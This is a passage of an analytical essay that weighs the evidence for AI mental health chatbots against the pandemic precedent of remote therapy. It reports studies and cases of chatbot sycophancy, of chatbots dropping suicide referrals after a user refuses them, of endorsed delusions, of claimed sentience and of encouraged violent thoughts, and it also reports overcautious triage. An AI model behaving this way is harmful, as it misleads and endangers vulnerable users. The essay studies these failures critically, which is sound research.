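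The other trial favours AI. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that distressed university students were less anxious after 12 weeks with a conversational AI platform than after face-to-face group therapy. If that difference is real, AI was noninferior on that measure whatever the margin. But the comparison was with group rather than individual therapy, and distressed students are not the same as patients with a diagnosis. The investigators, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, think AI is "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool".

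That trial also reassessed students three months after treatment ended, about six months after it began. The two longest follow-ups in Im and Woo's review lasted three to four months and were for tools aimed at young adults with depression or at people with insomnia. Observational studies of newer products have not lasted longer. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026) studied, over four and eight weeks, people who had signed up for the generative chatbot Clare.

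Only one trial in these searches lasted a year, and it showed no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises its results, which were published in *JAMA Network Open*. Researchers gave 400 pregnant women and new parents from ethnic minorities in the United States either a generative chatbot about maternal health or a monthly children's book. After 12 months, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher than the book group on an anxiety questionnaire and 0.23 points lower on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Neither difference was significant.

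This null result is more informative than most. Scores on those two questionnaires varied by about 5 points in the Swedish trial. If they varied as much here, the intervals rule out a benefit of more than about 0.2 standard deviations. The trial is good evidence that handing out a health chatbot does not by itself improve a population's mental health over a year. It is weaker evidence of how a therapy tool would affect people who are already ill, because the chatbot covered maternal health in general and participants did not need to be anxious or depressed to join. Heavier users were also more anxious, perhaps because anxious people asked more questions, or because the answers worried them.

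### How this compares with the evidence on remote care

The research on remote care has many gaps, but it is clearly stronger than the research on AI tools.

| | Remote care | AI mental health tools |
|---|---|---|
| Usual comparator | In-person care, often the same treatment | Waiting list, usual care, reading material or another chatbot |
| Typical length | 24 weeks on average in the trials that Hagi and colleagues pooled | One to nine weeks for nearly all the trials above |
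| Longest useful follow-up | 12 months after CBT for generalised anxiety, with video noninferior | 12 months with a maternal health chatbot, with no benefit |
| Diagnoses | Depression, anxiety disorders, PTSD and others; patient records add schizophrenia and bipolar disorder | Mostly symptoms of depression and anxiety, often without a diagnosis |
| Severity | Mild to severe, though some trials took only stable patients | Mostly mild to moderate; several trials excluded people at risk of suicide or self-harm |

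The most important difference between trials of remote care and trials of AI tools is the comparator. Researchers who study remote care usually test whether a therapy still works over video, and they can assume the therapy is effective because decades of other trials support it. Researchers who study AI tools have to show that the treatment works at all before they compare it with therapy. Hagi and colleagues could pool many direct comparisons of video with in-person care, but no similar pool exists for generative tools and therapists.

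The participants were also less ill. In seven of the ten trials that Yuan and colleagues pooled, they had symptoms below the threshold for a diagnosis or came from a non-clinical group. Hlynsson and colleagues excluded people with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide, and McFadyen and colleagues excluded anyone who reported being at risk of harming themselves or others. Such exclusions are reasonable in a trial of a new treatment, and the Japanese trial of video care made a similar one. For remote care, however, researchers could later use health service records, which included the patients the trials had left out. The concern about schizophrenia came from those records. Health services have no comparable records of people who talk to a chatbot at home.

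Teams have already run at least 20 randomised trials of generative AI tools, whereas most of the early research on remote care in 2020 consisted of staff surveys. Reviewers can therefore say more about how AI tools affect average short-term symptoms than Appleton and colleagues could about emergency remote care. However, the doctors and therapists of 2020 were giving treatments that earlier trials had tested for years.

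### Why beating a waiting list does not show equality with therapy

A trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list cannot show whether the chatbot works as well as therapy, because nobody in the trial had therapy. Suppose the chatbot beats the waiting list by 0.5 standard deviations. Therapy might have beaten the same waiting list by 0.5, which would make the two equal, or by 0.9, which would make the chatbot worse by 0.4. A loss of 0.4 is larger than any of the stricter margins used for video would allow.

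Comparing a chatbot's effect in one trial with therapy's effect in another works only if the two waiting lists held similar people who fared similarly. The difference is also less certain than either effect alone. If each effect has a margin of error of 0.3, the difference has a margin of about 0.42, so a chatbot that looked as good as therapy could still be worse by 0.4.

The Swedish trial shows that a waiting list is easy to beat, since a good self-help course can do so by a large margin without a therapist or an AI. People who took the online course with no comments from anyone finished with an average score of 24.4, compared with 40.0 for people on the waiting list. That gap is about 1.4 standard deviations, considerably larger than Therabot's 0.85. More than half of the self-help group gave no final score, so the true gap may be smaller, and social anxiety may respond differently from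 depression. The trial also left open whether AI comments were as good as human ones, even though all the treatments together beat the waiting list by 1.23 standard deviations.

Waiting-list trials also tend to overestimate the treatment's effect. People on the waiting list know they aren't being treated yet, and they report their own symptoms. They may also put off looking for other help because they expect to get treatment soon. Kuta and colleagues told their questionnaire-only group not to use any chatbot for psychological support. That is sensible for testing whether chatbots have any effect, but it makes the comparison group less like the public, many of whom now use chatbots this way.

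A chatbot that fails to beat a workbook may still be useful. Both groups in the Limbic Care trial improved, and a workbook based on CBT may well help. They may also have improved because the researchers recruited people whose scores were high that week, and such scores tend to fall on their own. The trial had no third group that received nothing, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from either product.

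### Tools meant to supplement care

Supporters of AI tools can reply that equality with therapy is the wrong test. Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, described to VTDigger a patient who leaves a session with an assignment and has a chatbot to help with it. A tool used this way has to make therapy work better, but it doesn't have to be able to replace the therapist. For people with no therapist, a waiting list is a realistic comparison, and a benefit of 0.2 or 0.3 at little cost could be well worth having.

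The reply is sound, and some early evidence supports it. Im and Woo describe an observational study of 244 patients in group CBT in England's public therapy service, some of whom used the Limbic Care app between sessions. The recovery rate was 25 percentage points higher among app users, and their odds of dropping out were about a third of the others'. The study did not assign the app at random, so part of that gap may be because app users were more motivated. Cavalera and colleagues cite a randomised trial with 60 people in which 93% of chatbot users entered treatment within three months, compared with 70% of the control group. If that result holds more widely, a chatbot can lead people towards human care.

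Researchers who test such tools often take the same view of their role. In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025) tried GPT-4 with Afghan women and concluded that it should complement psychotherapy. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues (2026) piloted a language-model chatbot as an addition to group CBT for students.

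But to show that a supplementary chatbot improves therapy, researchers have to compare therapy plus the chatbot with therapy alone, and none of the four main trials did that. For people without a therapist, the fair comparison is with whatever else they could easily have, such as a free workbook or an ordinary chatbot. Limbic Care kept people more engaged than a workbook but did not reduce symptoms more, and ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT. The length of a trial also matters, because someone with no other care may rely on the tool for years. The lower standard for supplements no longer applies once a health service offers the tool in place of appointments. The service then needs to know how the tool compares with those appointments, which a trial against a waiting list cannot show.

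## Which conditions of the pandemic case differ for AI

The rapid move to remote care in 2020 left much of treatment unchanged. Licensed clinicians remained responsible for care, used treatments already tested in trials, and mostly saw their services' existing patients. One clinician's mistakes did not spread to others, and patients could later return to the clinic. AI that works under a clinician meets most of these conditions, but a general chatbot that someone uses alone meets almost none. Researchers can also audit AI tools in ways they cannot audit therapists.

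### A clinician who answers for the care

A psychiatrist who phoned a patient in April 2020 had the same duty of care as when seeing that patient in person a month earlier. Cavalera and colleagues define human psychotherapy by the licensed clinician "who retains clinical responsibility", so their definition includes phone and video sessions but excludes automated systems.

When an AI tool works alone, it is unclear who takes on that responsibility. In 2026 slides for the Society for Digital Mental Health, Coder argues that the developer of a general chatbot is often protected from liability because it does not market the product for clinical use. A clinician who relies on the output may be liable, and courts have not tested the extent of a hospital's liability for a chatbot it deploys. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) has asked for rules that divide liability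 among developers, health organisations and clinicians.

A careful company can fill part of the gap. At Woebot, an outside doctor chaired a safety committee, and staff reviewed conversations after the app detected worrying language. Darcy writes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report that more than 1.5 million people used Woebot and that the company detected no serious adverse events. But among so many people, some must have attempted suicide or been hospitalized for reasons unrelated to the app, so the count of zero suggests that the company learned of few such events.

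For AI tools that work without a clinician, this difference weakens the precedent more than any other. It hardly matters when a clinician uses AI as an aid and still makes the decisions.

### A treatment that was already proven

Therapists in 2020 delivered familiar treatments over a new medium, whereas researchers are still establishing how much generative AI tools help. Even when developers describe a tool as delivering CBT, its language model generates its own version of the therapy.

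According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), Jacobson said that his Therabot team first trained models on peer-support forums and psychotherapy transcripts. The results were unsafe or ineffective, so experts wrote new training material by hand. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, told the same meeting that experts should check whether a chatbot's dialogue keeps to the intended therapy. She said that if a chatbot starts using a new therapeutic strategy, that strategy needs its own trial.

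The first-wave research on remote care had a similar gap, since no paper checked whether therapists still delivered treatments as designed. But those therapists had trained in the treatments and used them for years. Generative tools lack that training and experience, so the precedent is weaker for them. That difference matters less for a rule-based tool whose replies come from a tested self-help course.

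### A treatment that stays the same

CBT did not change while researchers were studying it over video, but a chatbot can change within days and keep its name, as ChatGPT did in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that the company released on 24 and 25 April. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

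OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the few users who tried the update beforehand had liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and the company released it. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the evening of 27 April and restored the earlier version over the next day or so.

GPT-4o had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. A four-week trial could fit between two updates, but people in a one-year study of ordinary ChatGPT would have used several versions, and nobody could tell which version had helped or harmed them.

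Companies also withdraw products. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that Woebot's maker set 30 June 2025 as the app's last day. That same year, *Safety and User Experience*, by company researchers Campellone, Flom and colleagues, reported a randomised trial of a generative version. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that in November Joe Braidwood closed Yara AI, a therapy platform he had co-founded. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) quotes his explanation that when someone truly vulnerable reaches out, "AI becomes dangerous. Not just inadequate. Dangerous." The therapy app Ash left the United Kingdom in January 2026, about six months after launching there, because its maker saw no clear way to comply with regulation.

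General chatbots change even faster. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, having removed it once before and restored it when users objected. It retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, conversations begun with retired models continue by default on newer ones. Someone who had confided in one model for months would therefore get replies from a different model in the same conversation.

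A new version of a chatbot may be better or worse than the one it replaces. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested how long chatbots kept recommending outside help to a simulated user who had suicidal thoughts and refused it. In all five products tested, the newer of two consecutive versions stopped recommending it sooner. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer chatbots in four product lines. The newer chatbot recognised more psychiatric emergencies in two lines, fewer in one and the same share in the fourth. Each chatbot faced only 28 emergencies, so these changes amount to one or two cases.

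This difference weakens claims about long-term use the most. By the time a two-year study of a chatbot is finished, the version it tested may no longer be available. Developers could avoid this by keeping the tested version in service, but they would have to forgo improvements.

### Errors that stay separate

Suppose 10,000 people in crisis each face a 1% risk of a dangerous response. If they all have different clinicians whose mistakes are unrelated, about 100 people will get one, and that number will vary little. If they all use the same AI model, and each update has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that affects everyone, the average is still 100 people per update. But 99 updates in 100 will harm nobody, and the other will harm all 10,000. A trial would probably test a version without a fault and find nothing wrong.

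Real chatbots fall between these extremes because their replies depend on what users write. In the triage study, chatbots underestimated 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. If those errors had been independent, the confidence interval would be about 3.5% to 8%. Weilnhammer and colleagues allowed for errors to cluster by chatbot and by type of case, which gave an interval of 1.8% to 15.9%.

Remote care also had shared faults, since no clinician could see the patient on a phone call. Shared faults are also quicker to correct in software. OpenAI reversed its April update for everyone within days, and no health service could retrain thousands of therapists that fast. On balance, the difference still weakens the precedent, mainly for rare and severe harms, because a company has to notice a fault before it can correct it.

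### Patients whom a service knew

In 2020 a clinic usually had a patient's history, address and phone number, and staff could call again after a missed appointment. A general chatbot has little information beyond what the user types. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that people who lack insight into their illness may not ask about their mental health. Someone in a manic state might instead ask for help with a grand business plan, and a clinician would recognise the danger partly from what relatives said.

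Their test avoided this difficulty by putting every relevant fact into one message, usually more than 500 words long. Few people in a crisis write messages like that, so the chatbots would probably miss more emergencies in ordinary use.

A clinician on the phone to a suicidal patient could also arrange help directly. A general chatbot normally has to persuade the user to contact someone else and cannot check whether they did. This difference seriously weakens the precedent for consumer tools, but it matters much less for a tool that a clinician prescribes after assessing the patient.

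### A way back to in-person care

When clinics reopened, patients who had done badly with phone care could be seen in person again, but users of an AI tool may have no clinic to go back to. When the AI tool Ash left the United Kingdom, its maker surveyed users. According to Coder's slides, 27% of respondents turned to general-purpose AI and 26% went without support. The slides do not give the number of respondents, and the maker has an interest in showing that the withdrawal hurt people.

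People also have to want to go back. Anthony Becker, a US military psychiatrist, told the FDA meeting about patients whose relationships with AI tools had undermined their intention to spend more time with other people. In the small randomised trial, however, chatbot users entered treatment more often than the control group. The condition holds as well as it did in 2020 if a service keeps its appointments when it adds a tool, but fails if the service cuts them because it has the tool.

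### Harms in controlled studies

The evidence on missed suicide risk comes from simulations, which measure what chatbots write, not what happens to people. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. In each, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. The chatbots recommended help in 99.7% of first replies, but eight of the 17 stopped recommending it after a single refusal in at least half of their conversations.

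The average number of user refusals before a chatbot stopped urging outside help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. A high number does not necessarily mean good care. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply during the refusals, while Gemini kept repeating the referral but hardly ever asked about safety after the user changed the subject. The chatbots asked what was stopping the person from seeking outside help in only 2% of the replies that urged it. Those that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is the opposite of what suicide-prevention courses teach the public to do.

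Chatbots can also be too cautious. In the triage study, 97% of wrong answers were too urgent, and the chatbots correctly placed only about a fifth of the cases that needed an appointment within a week. Such errors could send people to emergency departments unnecessarily or lead them to ignore the advice. In the 23 emergencies they missed, the chatbots still recommended assessment within 48 hours, but they expressed high confidence every time. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes an earlier comparison by the research organisation RAND in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were consistent when the risk was very low or very high, and variable in between.

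*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. The researchers gave each model a conversation up to a certain message and scored its next reply. GPT-4o showed delusion-linked behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 16%. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32%, so progress was uneven. The original replies scored 86%, but the researchers had picked stretches of conversation in which the harmful behaviour occurred, so comparison with that figure makes every retested model look better than it is.

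Adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%. Safety tests based on short conversations may therefore miss behaviour that heavy users encounter. The software that scored the replies agreed only moderately with human raters, so small differences between models mean little.

Sycophancy has been easier to test in experiments with people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who received sycophantic replies about a personal conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. User satisfaction, which early studies of remote care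 relied on heavily, is thus a poor guide to whether a chatbot is good for people. However, the participants were not patients, and the experiments did not follow them for long.

Evidence on emotional dependence is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a randomised study in which people who trusted the chatbot more, or saw it as a friend, were more dependent on it at the end. The researchers had not assigned trust or friendship at random, so dependence may have come first, or loneliness may have caused both. According to *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), studies that assign people to talk to a chatbot have typically lasted three to five weeks. That is too short to detect dependence that takes months to develop.

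### Chat logs and lawsuits

Case reports describe severe harm but don't measure how common it is. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of whom they found through a support group. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. About one in three disclosures of violent thoughts met with encouragement from the chatbot.

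The researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users. Some of these people might have become deluded without a chatbot. Nearly 90% of the chatbot messages in the collection, the best record of severe harm, came from GPT-4o, which has since been withdrawn from ChatGPT. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, according to The Decoder. Most involve GPT-4o, perhaps partly because so many people used it.

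Lawsuits are even weaker evidence because each complaint gives only one side's account. Coder lists four, all over suicides. One was settled in January 2026, and the other three were continuing. In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's death, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

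This evidence doesn't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many comparable people used chatbots and were unharmed or helped. But some of the same chatbot behaviour appears in both the cases and the experiments, including agreeing too much and failing to steer people towards others. That makes it more plausible that chatbots contributed to some of the harm.

### What the FDA's advisers discussed

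On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed generative AI devices for mental health. General chatbots were outside its remit. The FDA had not yet authorised any AI device for mental health, so it asked the committee about a hypothetical one. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a prescription tool that adults with major depression would use alone at home. The example patient had repeatedly refused therapy from a person.

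Members thought such a tool could bring treatment to people sooner, especially in rural areas, and help to identify patients who needed more care. They also saw serious risks. The tool might miss signs of self-harm, invent advice or become less accurate over time, a problem known as drift. It could magnify bias across many patients, expose private data, encourage overuse and exclude people with poor digital access or literacy. The two official summaries list these safeguards, among others:

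| Stage | What members wanted |
|---|---|
| Before prescribing | A full assessment by a clinician, including possible physical causes, and a plan in case the patient gets worse |
| In the tool | A one-tap route to further help, and reminders of what the tool is for |
| In trials | Comparators other than waiting lists, participants who resemble real patients, measures of daily functioning, and counts of missed safety signals |
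| After release | Checks for drift, overuse and adverse events, with information going back to the prescriber |
| On the label | A clear statement that the user is talking to AI, with the tool's limits, crisis information and privacy terms |

The FDA then asked about selling the tool without a prescription. Members would consider this for people with a confirmed diagnosis and mild symptoms if there were strong evidence of long-term safety. They were more worried about a tool that diagnosed and treated depression by itself, and most worried about one that did so for several conditions. For children and adolescents, they wanted separate large trials and continuous oversight by clinicians. They also feared a two-tier system in which poorer patients were treated by software and others by people.

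Speakers disagreed about who should test a tool after it changes. Jacobson wanted developers to do it, with the FDA auditing their process. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen said the FDA should examine drift before authorising a tool, because it too often approves products first and looks for problems later. Two speakers from MIT wanted the FDA to require that independent researchers be given access to test tools. Their proposal would best address failures like the one in April 2025, when the company's own checks missed the fault.

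The committee's advice does not bind the FDA. Members asked for trials over a substantial period, but neither summary gives a number of months.

### Where AI has the advantage

Three differences make AI tools easier to study than remote care was. One is that chatbots produce a complete written record, while most therapy sessions leave only the clinician's notes. In the Therabot trial, staff read every message in near real time and intervened when necessary. Woebot's staff labelled conversations to measure how often the app's detector for worrying language was right. These records contain some of the most private things people write, and they are useful only if someone examines them. For consumer products, that usually depends on the company.

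Trials of AI tools also recruit quickly. By recruiting online, the Limbic Care team enrolled nearly ten times as many people in its app group as the average arm had in the video therapy trials that Meyer-Keirath and colleagues reviewed. A large trial comparing a chatbot with a therapist would be harder because it would need many therapists. Fast recruitment also doesn't shorten the follow-up needed for 12-month results.

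Finally, researchers can keep one version of an AI tool unchanged and give it the same test as another. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes 90 simulated conversations, 30 with each of three named models, that clinicians rated for how well the chatbot handled suicide risk. Nepal and colleagues had written up their September conversations by mid-October, whereas the South London study of remote care took six years. This comparison somewhat overstates how much faster AI can be evaluated, because Nepal and colleagues measured chatbot replies and the London study measured hospital admissions.

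Frozen versions do not always remain available. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to developers after removing it from ChatGPT. But when Weilnhammer and colleagues tried in August 2026 to repeat some failed tests from March, they could no longer reach Grok-3 or Grok-4 through the service they had used.

The case for provisional use is stronger for AI tools in one respect. A health service that adopts a tool could learn about its faults within weeks if the maker shares transcripts, keeps the version unchanged and allows outside tests. Clinics had no comparable way to check remote care in 2020.

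### From clinician's assistant to consumer chatbot

Andrew Trister, chief medical officer of the health technology company Verily, suggested to the committee that health AI should have levels of autonomy like those for self-driving cars. Members agreed that a shared scale would be an important first step. The scale below ranks uses of AI by how many conditions they share with the pandemic case.

| Use of AI | Conditions that hold | Conditions that fail or are doubtful | How close to remote care in 2020 |
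|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling or note-taking for a clinician | Nearly all | A shared fault could affect many clinics | Very close |
| Drafts that a clinician checks before the patient sees them | Responsible clinician, known patient, way back | Depends on careful checking | Close |
| Exercises or conversation between a clinician's sessions | Responsible clinician, known patient, way back | Unproven benefit, changing versions, shared errors | Partly comparable |
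| Prescribed tool that the patient uses alone | Known patient; a way back if appointments remain | Clinician mostly absent, unproven treatment, changing versions, shared errors | Distant |
| Purpose-built consumer app | Perhaps a tested self-help method | Most of the others | Remote |
| General chatbot | None reliably | All six | Most remote |

One example close to the pandemic case comes from outside mental health. The law firm Steptoe describes UpDoc, an FDA-cleared diabetes app in which a patient's own doctor sets the treatment plan and a fixed formula calculates the insulin dose. The language model only handles the conversation, so a badly worded reply should not change the dose. Psychotherapy is harder to divide this way because much of the treatment is the conversation.

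Human oversight of a tool can also weaken without any change to its software. In the Swedish trial, a psychologist read every AI comment and never altered one. After a few hundred faultless drafts, a busy clinician may stop reading closely, leaving the patient with a tool that in effect works alone. At the FDA meeting, a committee member asked how to stop companies from meeting a rule on human oversight with too few staff. Chase Chick, whose company uses licensed counsellors to step in when conversations raise concerns, answered that regulations should require enough professionals for the number of users and hold them accountable if they cannot keep up.

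## Whether a shortage of care counts as an emergency

Health services acted on weak evidence in 2020 mainly because they had no time to collect better evidence, but a shortage of care that lasts for years leaves time for long trials. This difference weakens the argument early adopters of AI tools can make, that untreated illness is itself an emergency and services should accept weak evidence again. The need is certainly large, and many people who would use an AI tool have no clinician.

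### How many people go without care

SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and substance use, estimates from a survey of more than 60,000 people that 54.6 million adults had a mental illness in 2025, and that 50.9% of them received treatment. Among the 18.2 million adults with a serious mental illness, about a third received no treatment. SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) adds that medication was the most common treatment, so the share who had therapy is probably well below half.

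The *Behavioral Health Workforce Brief 2025* from HRSA, the US agency that tracks the health workforce, reports that the average wait for care is 48 days and that six in ten psychologists take no new patients. The psychologist figure dates from 2022, and HRSA had already published the 48-day figure in 2023. According to KFF's *Mental Health Care Health Professional Shortage Areas (HPSAs)*, 137 million Americans lived in officially designated shortage areas at the end of 2025, and those areas had about 27% of the practitioners they needed. Becker's Behavioral Health explains that an area usually qualifies by its number of residents per psychiatrist, so the shortage-area figures are a poor guide to the supply of therapists.

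Canada has similar trouble despite its public insurance. Before the pandemic, fewer than one in five young people in the Ontario study saw a doctor about their mental health within a week of leaving an emergency department.

Far more people are untreated than are looking for treatment. The National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *Numbers Don't Lie* reports that in 2024 only 21% of the 29.5 million untreated American adults with a mental illness, about 6 million people, felt they had an unmet need. Some of the others had probably recovered or had mild symptoms. Others may be ill without recognising it, and more therapists would not by themselves bring them into treatment. A chatbot they already use for other things might reach a few of them, which is a point in favour of AI.

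### How a shortage differs from the spring of 2020

| | Spring 2020 | A shortage of care |
|---|---|---|
| Who lacked in-person care | Nearly everyone at once | Some people, depending on where they live, what they can pay and how ill they are |
| Cause | An infection that made clinics dangerous | Too few clinicians, low pay for them and high costs for patients |
| Expected end | When the danger of infection passed | None in sight |
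| Realistic alternative | Interrupted care, as Appleton and colleagues stressed | A wait, a workbook, a family doctor, a general chatbot or nothing |
| Other remedies | Few at first | Hiring, training, better pay and wider insurance |

The American figures show a chronic problem. SAMHSA estimates that 21.0% of adults had a mental illness in 2021 and 20.6% in 2025, a difference too small to count as a change. Serious mental illness became less common, but the share of adults who attempted suicide rose from 0.7% to 0.9%. *Supply and Demand Modeling California's Behavioral Health Workforce*, from the UCLA Center for Health Policy Research, projected that all 58 California counties would be short of staff in 2025, and modelled supply and demand as far ahead as 2033.

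Money could relieve part of the shortage. Among people who felt they needed treatment and did not get it, 61.4% told SAMHSA they thought it would cost too much. SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026) shows that 53.8% of suicidal adults with health insurance had treatment, compared with 26.1% of those without, though the two groups also differ in other ways. Inseparable, a campaign group, reports in *Millions of Americans Locked Out of Mental Health Care* that psychiatrists in Wisconsin earn 54 cents for every dollar that medical and surgical clinicians earn. Better pay might keep some of them in practice, but training new ones takes years, which is too long for a person who needs help this month.

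*Fast Science* (Stegenga, 2023) proposes judging whether a threat justifies acting on hurried research by how large, imminent and plausible the threat is. Untreated mental illness is a large threat, and it is plausible because it is already happening. Imminence is harder to judge. A suicidal person may need help within days, but the shortage of care has lasted for years. A two-year trial that began in 2023 would have reported its results by now, and the health system would still have much the same shortage.

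Stegenga also requires that research on a remedy not rest on the same doubtful assumptions as the estimate of the threat. Supporters of AI tools can break this rule. The crisis looks bigger if they count every untreated adult as someone who wants therapy and cannot get it, and the benefit looks bigger for the same reason if they then assume that every chatbot user would otherwise have had no help.

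Under American law, one condition for emergency authorisation of a medical product is that no approved alternative is available or adequate, according to FDLI's *FDA Emergency Use Authorization* (2021). Therapy is adequate for many patients but unavailable to some, so whether this condition is met would vary by patient. Software without AI is sometimes an alternative too. According to FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, none of which used AI.

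### When a tool is better than nothing

"Better than nothing" is a fair standard only for people who would otherwise have had nothing. The calculation below uses invented figures for illustration, although its value for the AI tool is within the range that trials have found for depression.

Suppose that an AI tool improves symptoms by 0.30 standard deviations compared with no care, and that therapy from a person improves them by 0.60. Let s be the share of the tool's users who would have had therapy if the tool did not exist. Each of these users loses 0.30, because they get 0.30 in place of 0.60. Each of the others gains 0.30. The average is:

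net effect = 0.30 × (1 − s) − 0.30 × s = 0.30 − 0.60s

| Share who would have had therapy (s) | Average net effect |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 25% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | −0.15 |

The tool does more harm than good once s passes 50%. That threshold is the tool's effect divided by therapy's effect, so it changes as estimates of either effect change. If the tool's effect is only 0.20, the threshold falls to 33%. If the tool's effect is 0.30 but the people who would otherwise have had nothing could easily have had a workbook with an effect of 0.20, the tool adds only 0.10 for them, and the threshold falls to 25%.

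When s is 25%, the tool does good on average but leaves a quarter of its users worse off than they would have been without it. If those users are also the most seriously ill, a health service might reasonably reject the tool despite its average benefit.

A real shortage raises the tool's net benefit. When every therapist is fully booked, a user who gives up a place frees it for somebody else. If that person would otherwise have had no care, they gain 0.60, which cancels the 0.60s in the formula and leaves a benefit of 0.30 per user across the whole population. This holds only if the service keeps the place open and the next person can afford it. If the service cuts the appointment because it has the tool, the 0.60s loss remains.

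Many people would use a tool while they wait for therapy. Suppose that the wait is seven weeks, close to the American average, and that each treatment has its full effect from the first day until it ends. The table shows each patient's total benefit over a year, calculated by multiplying the size of the benefit by the number of weeks it lasts.

| What the patient does | Weeks with no care | Weeks with the tool only | Weeks with therapy | Total benefit |
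|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits without a tool | 7 | 0 | 45 | 27.0 |
| Uses the tool while waiting | 0 | 7 | 45 | 29.1 |
| Uses the tool and joins the waiting list 7 weeks late | 0 | 14 | 38 | 27.0 |
| Uses the tool and joins the waiting list 26 weeks late | 0 | 33 | 19 | 21.3 |

A tool that patients use only while they wait for care brings a small benefit. If it also leads a patient to put off asking for help, a delay of seven weeks cancels that benefit, and a delay of six months does far more harm than the tool did good. People could easily delay that long without noticing, because relieving some of their distress also removes some of their reason to seek care.

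### Whether AI replaces human care or leads to it

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences report concludes that it "remains unclear" whether digital tools mainly lead people to human care or replace it. It also finds that nobody has systematically evaluated how a large deployment of AI mental health tools affects equality of access.

The most encouraging result still comes from the small randomised trial in which chatbot users entered treatment more often than the control group. But that result may not apply to chatbots that keep people talking instead of steering them towards a particular service.

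At Virtua Health, patients offered Woebot followed up more often than patients given ordinary referrals, and on average they had more than three times as many encounters with the app as the others had through their referrals. Darcy also reports that the Woebot patients' depression and anxiety scores fell by a full category, for instance from moderate to mild, within eight weeks. She gives no figure for how many of them went on to see a clinician, so their frequent use of the app could mean either that it helped people who had no other care or that it replaced referrals they would have completed.

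The survey of former Ash users comes closest to a direct estimate of s, because respondents reported what they did once the tool was gone. If each respondent gave one answer, 53% turned to general-purpose AI or went without support, so at most 47% moved to human care, which would put s below the 50% threshold in the example. The true share could be much lower, since the 47% may include people who turned to friends or other apps. The survey also cannot show how many people had put off therapy while using the app.

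Funders' decisions may matter more than users' choices. *An AI Chatbot May Be Your Next Therapist*, an opinion article on the KFF Health News site, warned that American insurers might offer chatbots to meet their legal duty to cover mental health on the same terms as physical health, because chatbots cost less than a panel of therapists. Arthur Kleinman, a psychiatrist and anthropologist who contributed to the Academy's report, expects companies to use the shortage as an argument that bots can replace people. Darcy also rejects replacement and wants chatbots to fill gaps in the health system. The two disagree about whether a company or insurer that profits from replacement will stop at filling gaps, and no study yet shows who is right.

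### Whether a crisis lowers the standard of evidence

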